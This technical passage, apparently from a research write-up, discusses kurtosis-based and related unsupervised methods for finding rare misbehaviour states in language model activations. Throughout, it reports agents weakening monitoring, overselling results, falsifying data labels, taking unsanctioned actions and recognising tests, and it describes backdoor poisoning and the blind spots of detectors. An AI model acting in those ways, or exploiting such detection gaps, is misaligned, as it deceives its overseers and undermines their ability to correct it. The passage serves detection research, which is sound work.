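All these rates depend heavily on whose traffic is measured and what counts as misbehaviour. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research organisation Transluce graded thousands of real coding sessions. In the public dataset SWE-chat, agents weakened a monitoring or review process without permission in 1.9 per cent of sessions and seriously oversold their results in 1.8 per cent. In Transluce's own traffic, the figures were 0.0 and 0.1 per cent. The GPT-5 system card reported deceptive reasoning at a rate of 2.1 per cent, compared with 4.8 per cent for the earlier model o3. Among the kinds of deception that Williams and colleagues measured in GPT-5.4, the most common was stating fabricated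 facts, at 0.32 per cent, less than a sixth of the GPT-5 rate.

### Enrichment

Enrichment means running the search on data in which the behaviour is more common than in ordinary use. The simplest source is a set of tests that developers built to provoke the behaviour. For example, OpenAI keeps a set of "challenging prompts" from real conversations in which earlier models responded badly. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 produced harassing content in 0.063 per cent of ordinary responses and 21.0 per cent of responses to these prompts. At those rates, a sample of 10,000 responses would contain about six cases if drawn from ordinary use and about 2,100 if drawn from the challenging prompts.

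Most of the gain comes from increasing k, the number of cases. With about 330 times as many cases, the Δ needed for a raw kurtosis search falls by a factor of 4.3. Discarding ordinary activations without adding new cases helps much less, because it raises the kurtosis of the state and of a one-point false find by the same factor. It helps only against broad false peaks and harmless features that are common in the discarded text.

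Too much enrichment can also make a state harder to detect. The harassment rate of 21.0 per cent is almost exactly the point at which a one-sided state has zero excess kurtosis. With one activation per response and Δ = 6, κ is 0.02, lower than the 0.13 the same state would have at one in ten thousand. Tests often produce rates in this region. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 per cent. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be from about 11 to 35 per cent. GPT-6 Astra tried to get round a warning in 19 per cent of runs in one of OpenAI's tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 64 per cent.

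Mixing ordinary activations back into the sample is an easy way to remove the blind point. Kurtosis is highest when the state makes up somewhat less than 1/Δ² of the sample, or about 2 per cent for Δ = 6. Using every token often has the same effect. If the state occurs in 21 per cent of responses and lasts for 20 tokens in 1,000, it makes up only 0.42 per cent of tokens, and κ is 4.0. Adding squared skewness to the score also removes the blind point.

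Mixing test prompts with ordinary ones has a drawback, because the two differ in other ways and models can often distinguish them. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. It classified at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests as tests, and 5.4 per cent of the real ones. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote about how it would be graded or monitored in 62 per cent of runs on tests of scheming and in 0.12 per cent of ordinary conversations.

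Suppose 2 per cent of a mixed sample is test activations, the model represents all of them as "this is a test", and the harmful behaviour is present in 21 per cent of them. The behaviour then makes up 0.42 per cent of the sample and has a κ of 4.0 at Δ = 6. The representation "this is a test" makes up 2 per cent and has a κ of 7.7 at the same Δ, so the search would find it first.

Using only test data avoids this contrast but brings back the blind point, and the model's awareness of the test may still vary between transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's finding that in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. A search that maximises kurtosis would miss a group of that size, but one that maximises squared kurtosis could find it.

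A test that often elicits misbehaviour from one model may rarely do so with the next. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave two OpenAI models a simulated research task in which they could falsify data labels. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 17 of 10,000. At those rates, collecting 100 cases would take about 280 runs with the older model and 59,000 with the newer one. GPT-6 Astra also often said it was being tested, so Apollo did not treat the low rate as strong evidence that the model was well aligned.

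The deeper problem is that enrichment requires researchers to guess what they are looking for. To choose prompts that provoke falsified data, they have to think of falsified data first. They can then usually write instructions for a grader too, and use the labelled examples to estimate the direction, with accuracy that improves as the square root of the number of cases. Behaviours that nobody thought of do not become more common in the enriched sample, and may become rarer if they occur mostly in the ordinary conversations that the tests replaced.

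Researchers could favour long agent tasks, or tasks in which the model ran into an access restriction, without specifying what it might do there. This looser guess keeps more of the advantage of searching without labels. The gap between SWE-chat and Transluce's own traffic shows how much the choice of source alone can change the rate. To estimate the rate of very rare failures, Williams and colleagues similarly suggest sampling more heavily where misbehaviour is likely, then correcting for the skewed sampling. They note that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance is about 10 per cent, and a single appearance would give a search only one response to work with.

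## Tests on data with known rare groups

Statisticians have tested kurtosis searches and related methods on datasets where they already knew which points were unusual. Most of these datasets had between five and a hundred dimensions, and the unusual points made up from 0.2 to 40 per cent of the data. Similar experiments on neural networks use deliberately corrupted training examples.

### Outliers found by extreme kurtosis

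In 2001, Daniel Peña and Francisco Prieto proposed a method that uses kurtosis to find outliers. It finds the direction of highest kurtosis, removes that direction from the data and repeats until it has one direction per dimension. It then does the same for the lowest kurtosis, since a large group of outliers lowers kurtosis. A point is suspect if it lies too far from the median along any of these directions.

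Peña and Prieto (2007), in *Combining Random and Specific Directions for Outlier Detection and Robust Estimation*, tested the method on Gaussian data with 5, 10 or 20 dimensions and 100 or 200 points. Between 10 and 40 per cent of the points formed a separate cluster of outliers. They drew 100 samples for each setting and counted the method as successful only if it caught every outlier. It succeeded in 88 per cent of samples overall and wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of ordinary points.

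When outliers made up 10 per cent of the data, the success rate was never below 95 per cent. But it was much lower for larger groups in 20 dimensions, when the outliers were as spread out as the ordinary points and about 45 standard deviations away. The success rate was then 0 per cent with 20 per cent outliers, 1 per cent with 30 per cent and 60 per cent with 40 per cent.

The blind point at 21 per cent explains much of this. However far away the outliers are, a group of 20 per cent has an excess kurtosis of at most 0.25. In pure noise with d = 20 and n = 200, a direction aimed at one typical point already scores about 1.1. A group of 10 per cent scores about 5, well clear of that. The explanation is incomplete, though, because at ten times the distance the method did find the group of 20 per cent, while still missing the group of 30 per cent. (The 2007 paper prints the blind point as 28.9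 per cent. That number is 1/√12, which has to be subtracted from one half to give 21.1 per cent.)

Peña and Prieto improved the method by adding random directions, each perpendicular to a flat surface through a small batch of points. With only two kurtosis directions, those of highest and lowest kurtosis, the combined method succeeded in 97.5 per cent of samples and flagged 0.8 per cent of ordinary points. Random directions help here because the outliers are so distant. In 20 dimensions, a gap of 45 standard deviations is still about 10 along a typical random direction. In 768 dimensions, a gap of 6 shrinks to 0.2, so adding random directions would not help find the rare state in the running example.

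### Invariant coordinate selection

Invariant coordinate selection replaces the search with a matrix calculation. It computes two different measures of the data's spread and looks for directions along which they disagree. The version most relevant here compares second moments with fourth moments:

1. Whiten the data, so that the covariance matrix becomes the identity.
2. Compute a second matrix, K = average of |x|² x xᵀ / (d + 2), which gives more weight to points far from the centre.
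3. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of K. For Gaussian data, every eigenvalue is one. A direction with excess kurtosis κ, in otherwise Gaussian data, has the eigenvalue 1 + κ/(d + 2).
4. Keep the directions whose eigenvalues are clearly above one.
5. For each point, add up the squared projections on those directions, and flag the point if the total exceeds a cutoff.

This method needs no random starting direction and cannot get stuck in a local optimum. The matrix K has the same eigenvectors as the matrix Mao and Wein analysed, which equals (d + 2)(K − I) in whitened data, so their sample-size results are relevant here too. *Eigenvectors of a kurtosis matrix as interesting directions to reveal cluster structure* (2010) shows that, for a broad family of mixtures, some of these eigenvectors span the same subspace that discriminant analysis would find with labels.

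In *ICS for Multivariate Outlier Detection with Application to Quality Control*, Archimbaud, Nordhausen and Ruiz-Gazen (2016) tested the method on simulated samples of 1,000 points, 20 of them outliers. They used five arrangements of outliers, including a single cluster six standard deviations from the rest. They chose how many directions to keep by comparing the eigenvalues with those from simulated Gaussian data of the same size. On average across the five arrangements, the method caught 97 per cent of the outliers in 6 dimensions, 91 per cent in 25 and 76 per cent in 50. It flagged between 0.6 and 0.8 per cent of ordinary points. When the data contained no outliers, it flagged about 0.1 per cent.

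The researchers also tested the Mahalanobis distance, a point's distance from the centre after whitening. Its detection rate fell from 94 per cent in 6 dimensions to 52 per cent in 50, and its false-alarm rate rose from 1.2 to 2.4 per cent. The Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations in every direction, so a deviation in any one direction matters less when more of the others contain only noise. In 50 dimensions, principal component analysis caught 84 per cent of outliers, more than invariant coordinate selection, but it also raised more false alarms (1.2 per cent). It had an advantage because the researchers chose the best number of components with hindsight.

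The industrial data are a better test because nobody designed them to suit the method. Both methods in the table found all the known outliers, so they differ only in their false alarms.

| Data | Dimensions | Points | Known outliers | False alarms, invariant coordinates | False alarms, Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass fragments | 11 | 112 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Production units | 55 | 520 | 2 | 1 | 52 |
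| High-tech parts | 88 | 902 | 2 | 5 | 119 |

The high-tech parts are the most convincing case because the labels came from outside the analysis. The manufacturer had checked each measurement separately and sold all 902 parts, and customers later returned two as defective. The success on the production units is less impressive because the two "true" outliers were the most severe ones in an earlier statistical analysis of the same data.

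The two production units show that the method can find outliers that pass the quality standard for every measurement taken separately. One unit combined a high value on one measurement with a low value on another, and the other unit did the reverse. The refusal example has the same kind of structure, because "harm recognised" and "refuse" usually move together. One of the two measurements was identical in 497 of the 520 units, and a standard robust method could not run on the data unless the analyst deleted that measurement, which would have hidden both outliers.

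The false-alarm counts for invariant coordinates depend on a human judgment about which directions to keep. Archimbaud and colleagues plotted the eigenvalues and kept the few directions that stood out by eye. When they used the comparison with Gaussian data instead, they kept 50 of the 88 directions for the high-tech parts, and false alarms rose from 5 to 87. They attribute this to the ordinary parts, whose measurements were probably not Gaussian. That would be a serious problem in a language model, where many ordinary features are non-Gaussian too.

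*ICS for complex data with application to outlier detection for density data* (2025) extended ICS to data in which each observation is a whole distribution. A researcher might use this to treat all the activations in one response as a single observation, which would avoid counting neighbouring tokens as independent examples.

### How accuracy depends on the size of the group

A detection rate depends on both finding the right direction and choosing a good cutoff. Radojičić and colleagues tested only the direction, measuring the cosine between the estimated direction and the best one. They simulated ten-dimensional data with 500 to 32,000 points and two groups up to about 4.5 standard deviations apart, drawing 1,000 samples for each setting. With 8,000 points or more, the cosine was generally close to one, except near the blind points. In small samples, skewness did better than kurtosis, perhaps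 because third moments are easier to estimate than fourth.

The next table uses their large-sample formulas to show how many times as much data an unlabelled method needs as labelled discriminant analysis to estimate the direction equally well. It covers a range of group sizes, again with the groups six standard deviations apart.

| Share in the smaller group | Kurtosis | Skewness |
|---|---|---|
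| 50% | 1.6 | fails |
| 30% | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| 20% | 440 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 5% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.1% | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 0.01% | 2.6 | 17 |

Lacking labels is a surprisingly small disadvantage for groups of about 1 per cent, and with kurtosis the disadvantage stays small down to 0.1 per cent. The formulas assume that the search has already found the right peak, so they are consistent with the earlier result that the number of examples an unlabelled search needs is the square of the number a labelled search needs.

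The simulations also made that peak easier to find, because Radojičić and colleagues took their starting directions from FOBI, a simple older method that uses the same fourth-moment matrix as invariant coordinate selection. In a 2025 paper, Radojičić and colleagues compared several ways of using skewness. They found that two methods based on matrix calculations are exactly as efficient in large samples as a direct search, so for skewness, at least, the search is unnecessary.

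### Cell types

Biologists face a similar problem when they look for unusual cells. Single-cell RNA sequencing measures the activity of thousands of genes in each cell, and the pattern of activity differs between cell types. In *Projection Pursuit with Applications to scRNA Sequencing Data*, Cui and Zhou (2019) applied a log-cosh approximation of negentropy to seven tables of blood cells, each with either 253 or 3,222 cells and between 212 and 3,576 genes.

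Principal component analysis kept cells of the same type together better than projection pursuit did. Cui and Zhou judged this from coloured plots and reported no detection rates or false alarms, so the result is only suggestive. It is also weak evidence about rare cells, because Cui and Zhou first removed every gene that was inactive in more than 80 per cent of cells. That filter would have removed any gene active only in a cell type that makes up less than a fifth of the sample, and such genes are the clearest markers of rare types.

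Another problem with the smallest table is that it has 14 times as many genes as cells. Cui and Zhou cite the theorem of Bickel and colleagues as reassurance that a projection separating the cell types must exist. But with so many more dimensions than points, the theorem also implies that a projection exists for any other grouping of the cells, including meaningless ones.

### Poisoned training data

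In a poisoning attack, an attacker adds corrupted examples to a neural network's training data. Each one has a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels, and a false label. The trained network then gives that label whenever the trigger appears. Poisoned data is a good test for unlabelled detection because researchers know exactly which examples they planted.

Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for poisoned images in the network's internal representations. They recorded the network's representation of every training image with a given label and found the direction in which these representations varied most. They then removed the images with the largest squared projections on that direction and retrained the network. In their experiments, the poisoned images typically made up 5 or 10 per cent of the attacked class.

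The method uses only variance, so it works when the poisoned group adds more variance than anything else in the class. A group of 10 per cent at Δ = 6 adds 3.2 to the variance of a direction that had a variance of one. The state in the running example adds only 0.0036. Even a large group can add less variance than an ordinary source of variation. In an example from Radojičić and colleagues, two groups are five standard deviations apart and the smaller one holds 30 per cent of the points, but principal component analysis picks another direction, which has a variance of 10.

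*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addresses this weakness by first whitening the representations with a robust covariance estimate, one that a minority of unusual points can hardly affect. The extra variance from the poisoned images, which ordinary whitening would remove, therefore remains visible. The final score combines several directions with extra variance and gives the most weight to those where it is largest.

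This is close to a version of invariant coordinate selection that compares a robust covariance matrix with the ordinary one. Archimbaud and colleagues tested such a version alongside the fourth-moment version. In 50 dimensions, the two caught 77 and 76 per cent of outliers, with false alarm rates of 0.9 and 0.8 per cent.

A rough calculation suggests that fourth moments need less data than the variance method when Δ⁴ > 2d. With a perfect estimate of the ordinary covariance, the variance method needs about d/(εΔ²)² activations. The fourth-moment matrix needs about 2d²/κ², which is 2d²/(ε²Δ⁸) for a rare state. Both scale as 1/ε², so rarity doesn't affect the comparison. Fourth moments need less data when Δ is above 6.3 for d = 768, or above 8.2 for d = 2,304. The state in the running example is just below the first threshold. Finding it would take about 59 million activations by variance, compared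 with the earlier estimate of 70 million by fourth moments.

### Anomaly detectors for language models

Researchers have also tried to flag unusual activations in language models, usually by comparing them with activations from trusted text. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this on models fine-tuned to answer normally in one context and make systematic errors in another. They fitted detectors to the trusted context and tested whether these could flag examples from the other. Some combinations of features and scores separated the two contexts very well on some tasks, but no detector worked across all the models and tasks.

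Many detectors of this kind use the Mahalanobis distance or something like it, with the mean and covariance taken from the trusted activations. They do not use fourth moments or look for a new direction, and they can score a single activation, so they need no minimum number of rare examples. They do need a trusted sample that covers ordinary use, because anything missing from it, such as an unfamiliar topic, may look as anomalous as misbehaviour. They are also subject to the dilution that Archimbaud and colleagues measured, which in 768 dimensions would largely hide the state in the running example.

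### Scaling the tests up

The high dimension of language models is less of an obstacle because activations are plentiful. The high-tech parts data have about 10 points per dimension, while a million activations from GPT-2 Small give about 1,300. At Δ = 6, a state that made up 2 per cent of activations, as in the simulations of Archimbaud and colleagues, would have an excess kurtosis of 7.7. By the same rough estimate as above, the fourth-moment matrix would need only about 20,000 activations to find this state in 768 dimensions. The running example needs 70 million because its state is 200 times rarer.

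Existing tests in comparable dimensions use large groups. Grozavescu and Girolami went up to 1,024 dimensions with two groups of equal size. When they repeated their comparison of kurtosis and principal components with 512 times as many restarts, the point at which the two performed equally well hardly moved. The limits they found therefore probably come from the data rather than from searches that stopped too early.

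False-alarm rates from these tests would be unusable at realistic rarities. A rate of 0.8 per cent means about eight false alarms among 1,000 points, alongside 15 correctly flagged outliers, but 8,000 false alarms among a million activations with 100 in the rare state. A stricter cutoff can fix this if the direction is right. With a Gaussian background and Δ = 6, a cutoff at four standard deviations would flag about 98 of the 100 rare activations and only 32 ordinary ones. Real projections have heavier tails, so they would produce more false alarms, and someone would have to read the flagged passages to find out how many more.

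Finding unusual combinations is the result most likely to carry over to language models. It depends on the relationship between two measurements, neither of which has to be extreme, and it worked on real data from production units with only two such cases. But those two cases stood out in a factory process where most parts were supposed to be alike. Ordinary text is not uniform in this way, and many of its harmless features also produce a small group of activations far from the rest.

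## What non-Gaussian directions in language models represent

Liu and Han's *ICA Lens*, published in June 2026, gives the most direct evidence of what a search for non-Gaussian directions finds in a language model. Liu and Han ran FastICA on three models and were able to label nearly all of a random sample of the directions it returned. Most labels name a word, a phrase or a topic, and none refers to the model deceiving anyone or failing to refuse.

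### Making FastICA work on activations

Liu and Han drew their million activations per layer from Pile-10k, a sample of a large public text collection, cutting each document to 1,024 tokens. They fitted each layer separately, with log-cosh as the contrast function.

Applied directly, FastICA usually failed to settle. With a million activations from GPT-2 Small, it converged in only 2 of 12 layers within the allowed number of rounds. Liu and Han made three changes:

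- **Row normalisation.** They divided each activation by its own length before centring and whitening, so that a few enormous activations could not dominate the fit.
- **A 95th-percentile rule.** Standard FastICA accepts a fit only when every direction has stopped moving. They also accepted fits in which 95 per cent had stopped, and flagged the others as unstable.
- **Refitting.** If a layer still failed, they halved the number of directions and tried again, down to a minimum of 16.

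The first two changes raised the number of accepted layers from 2 to 10 and cut the total number of rounds from 3,492 to 2,741.

Convergence does not show that a direction is real. Under the strict rule, the search converged in 9 layers with only 1,000 normalised activations and in 8 layers with a million. But 1,000 is barely more than GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, and in a sample that small even pure noise would contain many strongly non-Gaussian directions.

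Refitting standard FastICA with fewer directions can lose rare states, because its whitening step discards the directions with the least variance. In the refusal example, the circumvention is visible only in such a direction. This loss of directions probably affected much of Gemma 2 2B. The model has 2,304 dimensions, but the 47 components that Liu and Han sampled from its layers are all numbered 890 or below, which suggests that the number of directions was halved at least once.

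### How non-Gaussian the components are

In all three models, the components had even higher kurtosis than the directions of public sparse autoencoders. The 150 components that Liu and Han sampled for labelling have excess kurtosis ranging from −1.1 to 298, with a median of about 20. The rare state in the running example has an excess kurtosis of 0.13, lower than all but one of the 150.

When FastICA has to return as many directions as there are dimensions, the components near the bottom of this range are often just what remains after the strongly non-Gaussian ones. Ten of the 150 components had an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less. The annotators could not label six of these, labeled three with low confidence and labeled one with confidence. A rare state with a score of 0.13 would therefore be hard to notice even if FastICA returned it.

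### Labelling the components

Liu and Han sampled 50 components from each model. For each component, an annotator read the passages with the most extreme scores and proposed a short label. The annotator then wrote new sentences that should activate the component and close variants that should not.

A GPT-2 component labelled "After" scored −22.4 at the word "after" in a sentence about playing outside after finishing homework. This was the largest score in magnitude of any component at that word (the sign is arbitrary). Replacing "after" with "when" shrank the score to −1.0, and the component ranked 18th. A component labelled "Gaming language" scored 21.5 on advice about when to fight a dragon, but only 0.2 on a sentence about leaving before dinner that had the same grammar.

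The annotators labelled 142 of the 150 components, 127 of them with high confidence. A second annotator tested those 127 labels with new sentences and found 121 supported, 6 partly supported and none rejected. On a ten-point scale, 112 labels scored at least 8. This is good evidence that the components are more than noise, since a direction fitted to noise would not respond predictably to new sentences. It is weaker evidence for the exact labels, because the second annotator had already seen them and might not have chosen the same ones independently.

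The second annotator often narrowed a label. For example, "Scientific research, Citation" became "scientific reference-title final period" because the component responds to the full stop after a title in a reference list. Someone using the first label would have wrongly concluded that the component detects a topic.

Annotators can also make mistakes by relying on text the model has not yet processed. Liu and Han traced the word "bank" through a paragraph that uses it to mean a financial institution and a riverside. The last occurrence means a riverside, but the words that make this clear come after it. At that occurrence, the model has just processed text about counters and vaults, and financial components are among the strongest. The same problem would arise with deception, because a reader often learns only from later text that a statement was false.

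### The highest scores go to words and short phrases

Liu and Han defined a component's effective receptive field to measure how much context it depends on. They took the passages, usually about 20, where the component scored at least half its maximum. For each passage, they gave the model only the final token, then the final two, and so on up to 11, stopping when the component was again among the 15 strongest, with its original sign. The effective receptive field is the average number of tokens this took.

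Components that depend on more context tend to have lower kurtosis. The rank correlation between effective receptive field and excess kurtosis was between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. Median excess kurtosis was about 45 for the 54 components labeled as tied to single words, and about 12 for the 35 labeled as tied to a type of sentence or to the general subject or setting.

The two-group formula for kurtosis suggests why. If "after" makes up about one token in a thousand, an excess kurtosis of 298 means its activations lie about 35 standard deviations from the rest. A topic usually covers more tokens and has less clear boundaries, and spreading the same variance over more tokens lowers the kurtosis. For example, one GPT-2 component for finance rises at "bank" and stays active around "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash".

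There are clear exceptions, so a state that depends on a long context can still stand out if its activations lie far enough from the others. A Qwen component labelled "Memorized string in code snippet" has an excess kurtosis of 184 and often needs more than 11 tokens to reactivate. A Gemma component for citation markers has an excess kurtosis of 94 and needs 7.5 tokens on average. These examples don't show whether deception is such a state. The measure also cannot distinguish a state that depends on the previous 20 tokens from one that depends on an instruction thousands of tokens earlier.

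### Labels about bad behaviour

Two of the 150 labels look relevant to safety. A Qwen component labelled "Follow, violate rules" has an excess kurtosis of 23 and needs about two tokens of context. A Gemma component labelled "Accusation of bad behavior" has an excess kurtosis of 4.3 and needs 4.6 tokens. The second annotator supported both labels but renamed them "rule compliance/violation language" and "accusatory / blame discourse".

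These labels describe the text, not the model's own conduct. The accusation component might activate strongly when a model accurately summarises a fraud trial, and not at all when a model lies to its user in a bland, polite message. The rules component responds to both obeying and breaking rules, so one cannot tell from a high score which the text is about.

The accusation component also shows that kurtosis alone can't establish that a component is real. Its excess kurtosis is 4.3, but in 2,304 dimensions, a direction aimed at one typical noise activation reaches about 5.3. The evidence that this component is real comes from the test sentences.

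Liu and Han did not test whether FastICA can find a rare safety-relevant state, because their data could not have contained the behaviours that concern safety researchers. The models were reading documents written by other people rather than answering users, and they were base models, which developers train to predict text but not to refuse requests. Liu has since posted fits for the larger Qwen 3.5 9B Base and a fit of Qwen 3.5 2B whose name refers to UltraChat, a collection of chat dialogues. Dialogues would be more relevant, but only replies written by the model under study would show how that model behaves.

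### Why a million activations were enough

Finding a direction in one step would take an estimated d⁴ activations, or 350 billion. A million were enough partly because FastICA takes many steps, and partly because many of the directions it found are extremely non-Gaussian. By the earlier estimate of 6d³/κ², finding a direction takes only about 31,000 activations if its excess kurtosis is 298, and about 7 million if it is 20.

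The parallel search also has up to 768 starting points in GPT-2 Small. A million activations are enough to make progress from the starting point closest to a given target if the target's excess kurtosis is above about 5. Of the 50 components that Liu and Han sampled from this model, 47 are above that threshold.

FastICA would need about 1.3 billion activations to make progress towards the rare state in the running example, even from the closest starting point. These estimates are rough because they use kurtosis as the score and assume that all other directions are Gaussian.

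### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Liu and Han also used sparse probing to test whether the components are useful. This method picks the few directions that best separate one class of text from others, such as world news from other news, and trains a classifier on those alone. FastICA components were competitive with public sparse autoencoders and consistently better than principal components.

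Targeted probe perturbation tests whether directions can be used to alter one class without affecting others. It sets the directions most associated with a class to zero and measures the effect on each class's classifier. FastICA did better than the autoencoders when the test removed a small or moderate number of directions. The autoencoders caught up as it removed more, since they have many more directions to draw on. Liu and Han note that the results can depend heavily on the test's settings.

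Both tests use labelled classes that are fairly common. Sparse probing also averages activations over a whole text, so a state lasting 20 tokens in a 1,000-token text would barely change the average.

The two methods find partly the same directions. For each component, Liu and Han found the autoencoder direction with the highest absolute cosine similarity. In the sampled components, that similarity was typically about 0.43 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.75. The closest of 16,000 random directions in 2,304 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.09, so the typical match is far closer than chance would produce, but the weakest matches are not.

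Liu and Han see the weak matches as a sign that the methods complement each other, but the examples they list, the component with the weakest match in each model, only partly support this. The GPT-2 component responds to the word "water", and the second annotator confirmed its label. The other two have an excess kurtosis of 1.0 or less and low-confidence labels, so they may just be leftover components.

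### Kurtosis and interpretability in earlier work

Earlier results for ICA were less encouraging. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) compared several methods on the small model Pythia-70M. GPT-4 described each direction based on passages where it had high values, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the direction's values on other passages. The interpretability score was the correlation between predicted and actual values.

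Autoencoder directions scored highest overall. ICA was the best of the alternatives and did about as well as the autoencoder in layer 4. In a report from earlier in 2023, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, ICA directions in one of the model's MLP layers were no easier to interpret than that layer's individual neurons.

Liu and Han argue that these studies underestimated ICA by using a standard implementation that is unreliable on activations. That implementation failed in 10 of GPT-2's 12 layers, which makes their argument plausible. But Liu and Han did not use the 2023 score, so their results do not show that an improved ICA would beat autoencoders on it.

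Cunningham and colleagues also found that autoencoder directions with higher kurtosis tended to have higher interpretability scores. They give the correlation as 0.24 in their text and 0.15 in their table. Even at 0.24, kurtosis accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in scores. They attribute the correlation to the heavy tails of real features, which stand out against the roughly Gaussian interference from other features.

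Liu and Han offer another explanation, based on the effective receptive field. Directions with high kurtosis tend to respond to a word or short phrase, which a person or a language model can easily spot in the top passages. If so, the correlation partly reflects how easy a direction is to explain. A direction that represents a subtle state could be just as real but score poorly.

The automated score can also be too high. The earlier report found directions that stayed high throughout a passage, for example one full of numbers. A description such as "numeric values" distinguished these passages from random ones, which raised the score even though the description explained almost none of the variation within each passage. A direction that tracked the topic of a deceptive conversation could get a high score in the same way.

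### Using kurtosis to take neurons apart

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) applies kurtosis to a model's weights instead of its activations. When a neuron fires, it adds a fixed vector to the activation. Multiplying this vector by the model's output matrix gives one number for each token in the vocabulary, showing how strongly the neuron promotes or suppresses that token. These numbers have high kurtosis if the neuron strongly affects a few tokens and barely affects the rest.

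Many neurons mix several concepts. The method, called ROTATE, tries to separate them:

1. Start from one of the neuron's weight vectors.
2. Rotate it to raise the kurtosis over the vocabulary, with a penalty for moving too far from the original.
3. Save the result as a "vocabulary channel" and mask the tokens that gave it high kurtosis.
4. Repeat, up to 50 times.

Avrahamy and colleagues tested the channels by having a language model describe each one and write texts that did or did not fit the description. A channel passed if the fitting texts activated its neuron more strongly than the others did. Across two models, 46 to 71 per cent of channels passed, compared with 33 to 49 per cent of matched autoencoder directions and 17 to 25 per cent of random ones. In another test, removing a channel from a neuron's output weights made the channel's tokens 87 to 90 per cent less frequent in text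 decoded from those weights, while removing a different channel made those tokens slightly more frequent.

ROTATE needs no activations, so it could in principle find a channel for a behaviour that never appears in any sample. However, it can find only concepts that correspond to particular tokens, and Avrahamy and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have functions unrelated to the vocabulary. A channel that promoted "lie" and "deceive" would also be ambiguous in the same way as the accusation component, since it might help the model write about lies as well as tell them.

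The search also often converged on "glitch tokens" until Avrahamy and colleagues masked them. These tokens appeared so rarely in training that their vectors have extreme lengths. Such false finds resemble a direction aimed at one activation. Even in Gaussian noise with Gemma's 256,000 tokens and 2,304 dimensions, a direction aimed at a single token would have an excess kurtosis of about 21. Avrahamy and colleagues also tried ordinary FastICA on Gemma's weights, and it did no better than chance.

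### Interpretable directions in random models

A direction can be interpretable without reflecting anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They used a language model to explain a sample of the resulting directions, then tested how well each explanation identified the tokens that activated its direction.

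In the larger models, the directions from trained and random copies scored about equally well, probably because a random network still gives the same token similar activations each time, and an autoencoder can pick this up. A control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector scored near chance. Directions from random models responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth, while those from trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers.

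Liu and Han did not fit FastICA to a random model, so nobody knows how many of their components would also appear in one. The 65 components whose labels refer to a particular word or its spelling are the weakest evidence of learning. Components for topics and types of sentence are better evidence, but they tend to have lower kurtosis, so sorting by kurtosis may put the least informative components first. Avrahamy and colleagues have stronger evidence that the structure ROTATE looks for is learned. They found that kurtosis over the vocabulary was near zero in an untrained model and rose sharply early in training.

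Rarely active directions can also be hard to interpret. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* describes an autoencoder with 16,384 features, trained on a one-layer model. About 60 per cent of the features were active on fewer than one token in ten thousand, the rate in the running example. Nearly all of these features read the activations along almost the same direction. A second autoencoder, trained with a different random seed, learned nearly the same direction (cosine similarity 0.96), but attempts to interpret it failed.

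One commenter suggested that training pushes useless features to fire as rarely as possible, so they converge on a direction that leaves almost all the data on one side. FastICA has no such pressure. Still, this direction was rarely active and reproducible, two properties one would look for in a rare state, even though it may have been a by-product of training the autoencoder.

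## Competition from harmless features

A search that avoided every false find could still miss a rare state, because a language model has many other non-Gaussian directions. Most of the estimates so far assumed that activations are Gaussian in every direction but one. Real activations also reflect rare words, indentation, foreign languages and positions in a document, and each of these can score far higher than a rare state.

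The table lists five harmless components from the random sample that Liu and Han labelled. The last column shows how far from the rest a state must lie to reach the same excess kurtosis if it occurs at one token in ten thousand, according to the two-group formula.

| Component | Model | Excess kurtosis | Distance needed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| "End" | Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 268 | 44 |
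| Two spaces of indentation | Gemma 2 2B | 91 | 32 |
| Name of an XML tag | GPT-2 Small | 81 | 31 |
| Turkish text | Gemma 2 2B | 28 | 24 |
| Start of an article, after its title | Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 12 | 19 |

The state in the running example lies at 6 standard deviations and scores 0.13.

### Two rare features

Suppose a model has two rare features along perpendicular directions in whitened data, each six standard deviations from the rest of the data. One is harmless, perhaps a stock legal phrase, and occurs at one token in a thousand. The other is the state of concern and occurs at one token in ten thousand. The harmless feature ranks first because its excess kurtosis is 1.2, compared with 0.13 for the state of concern. The state would have to lie 10.5 standard deviations out to have the same kurtosis as the harmless feature.

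Most searches also end at the harmless feature. If the current direction has components p along the harmless feature and q along the state, one FastICA step with kurtosis as the score and unlimited data makes them proportional to 1.2p³ and 0.13q³. The search therefore moves towards the state only if q is more than about three times p, so it must start within 18 degrees of the state's direction. In the plane of the two features, only a fifth of random starts are that close.

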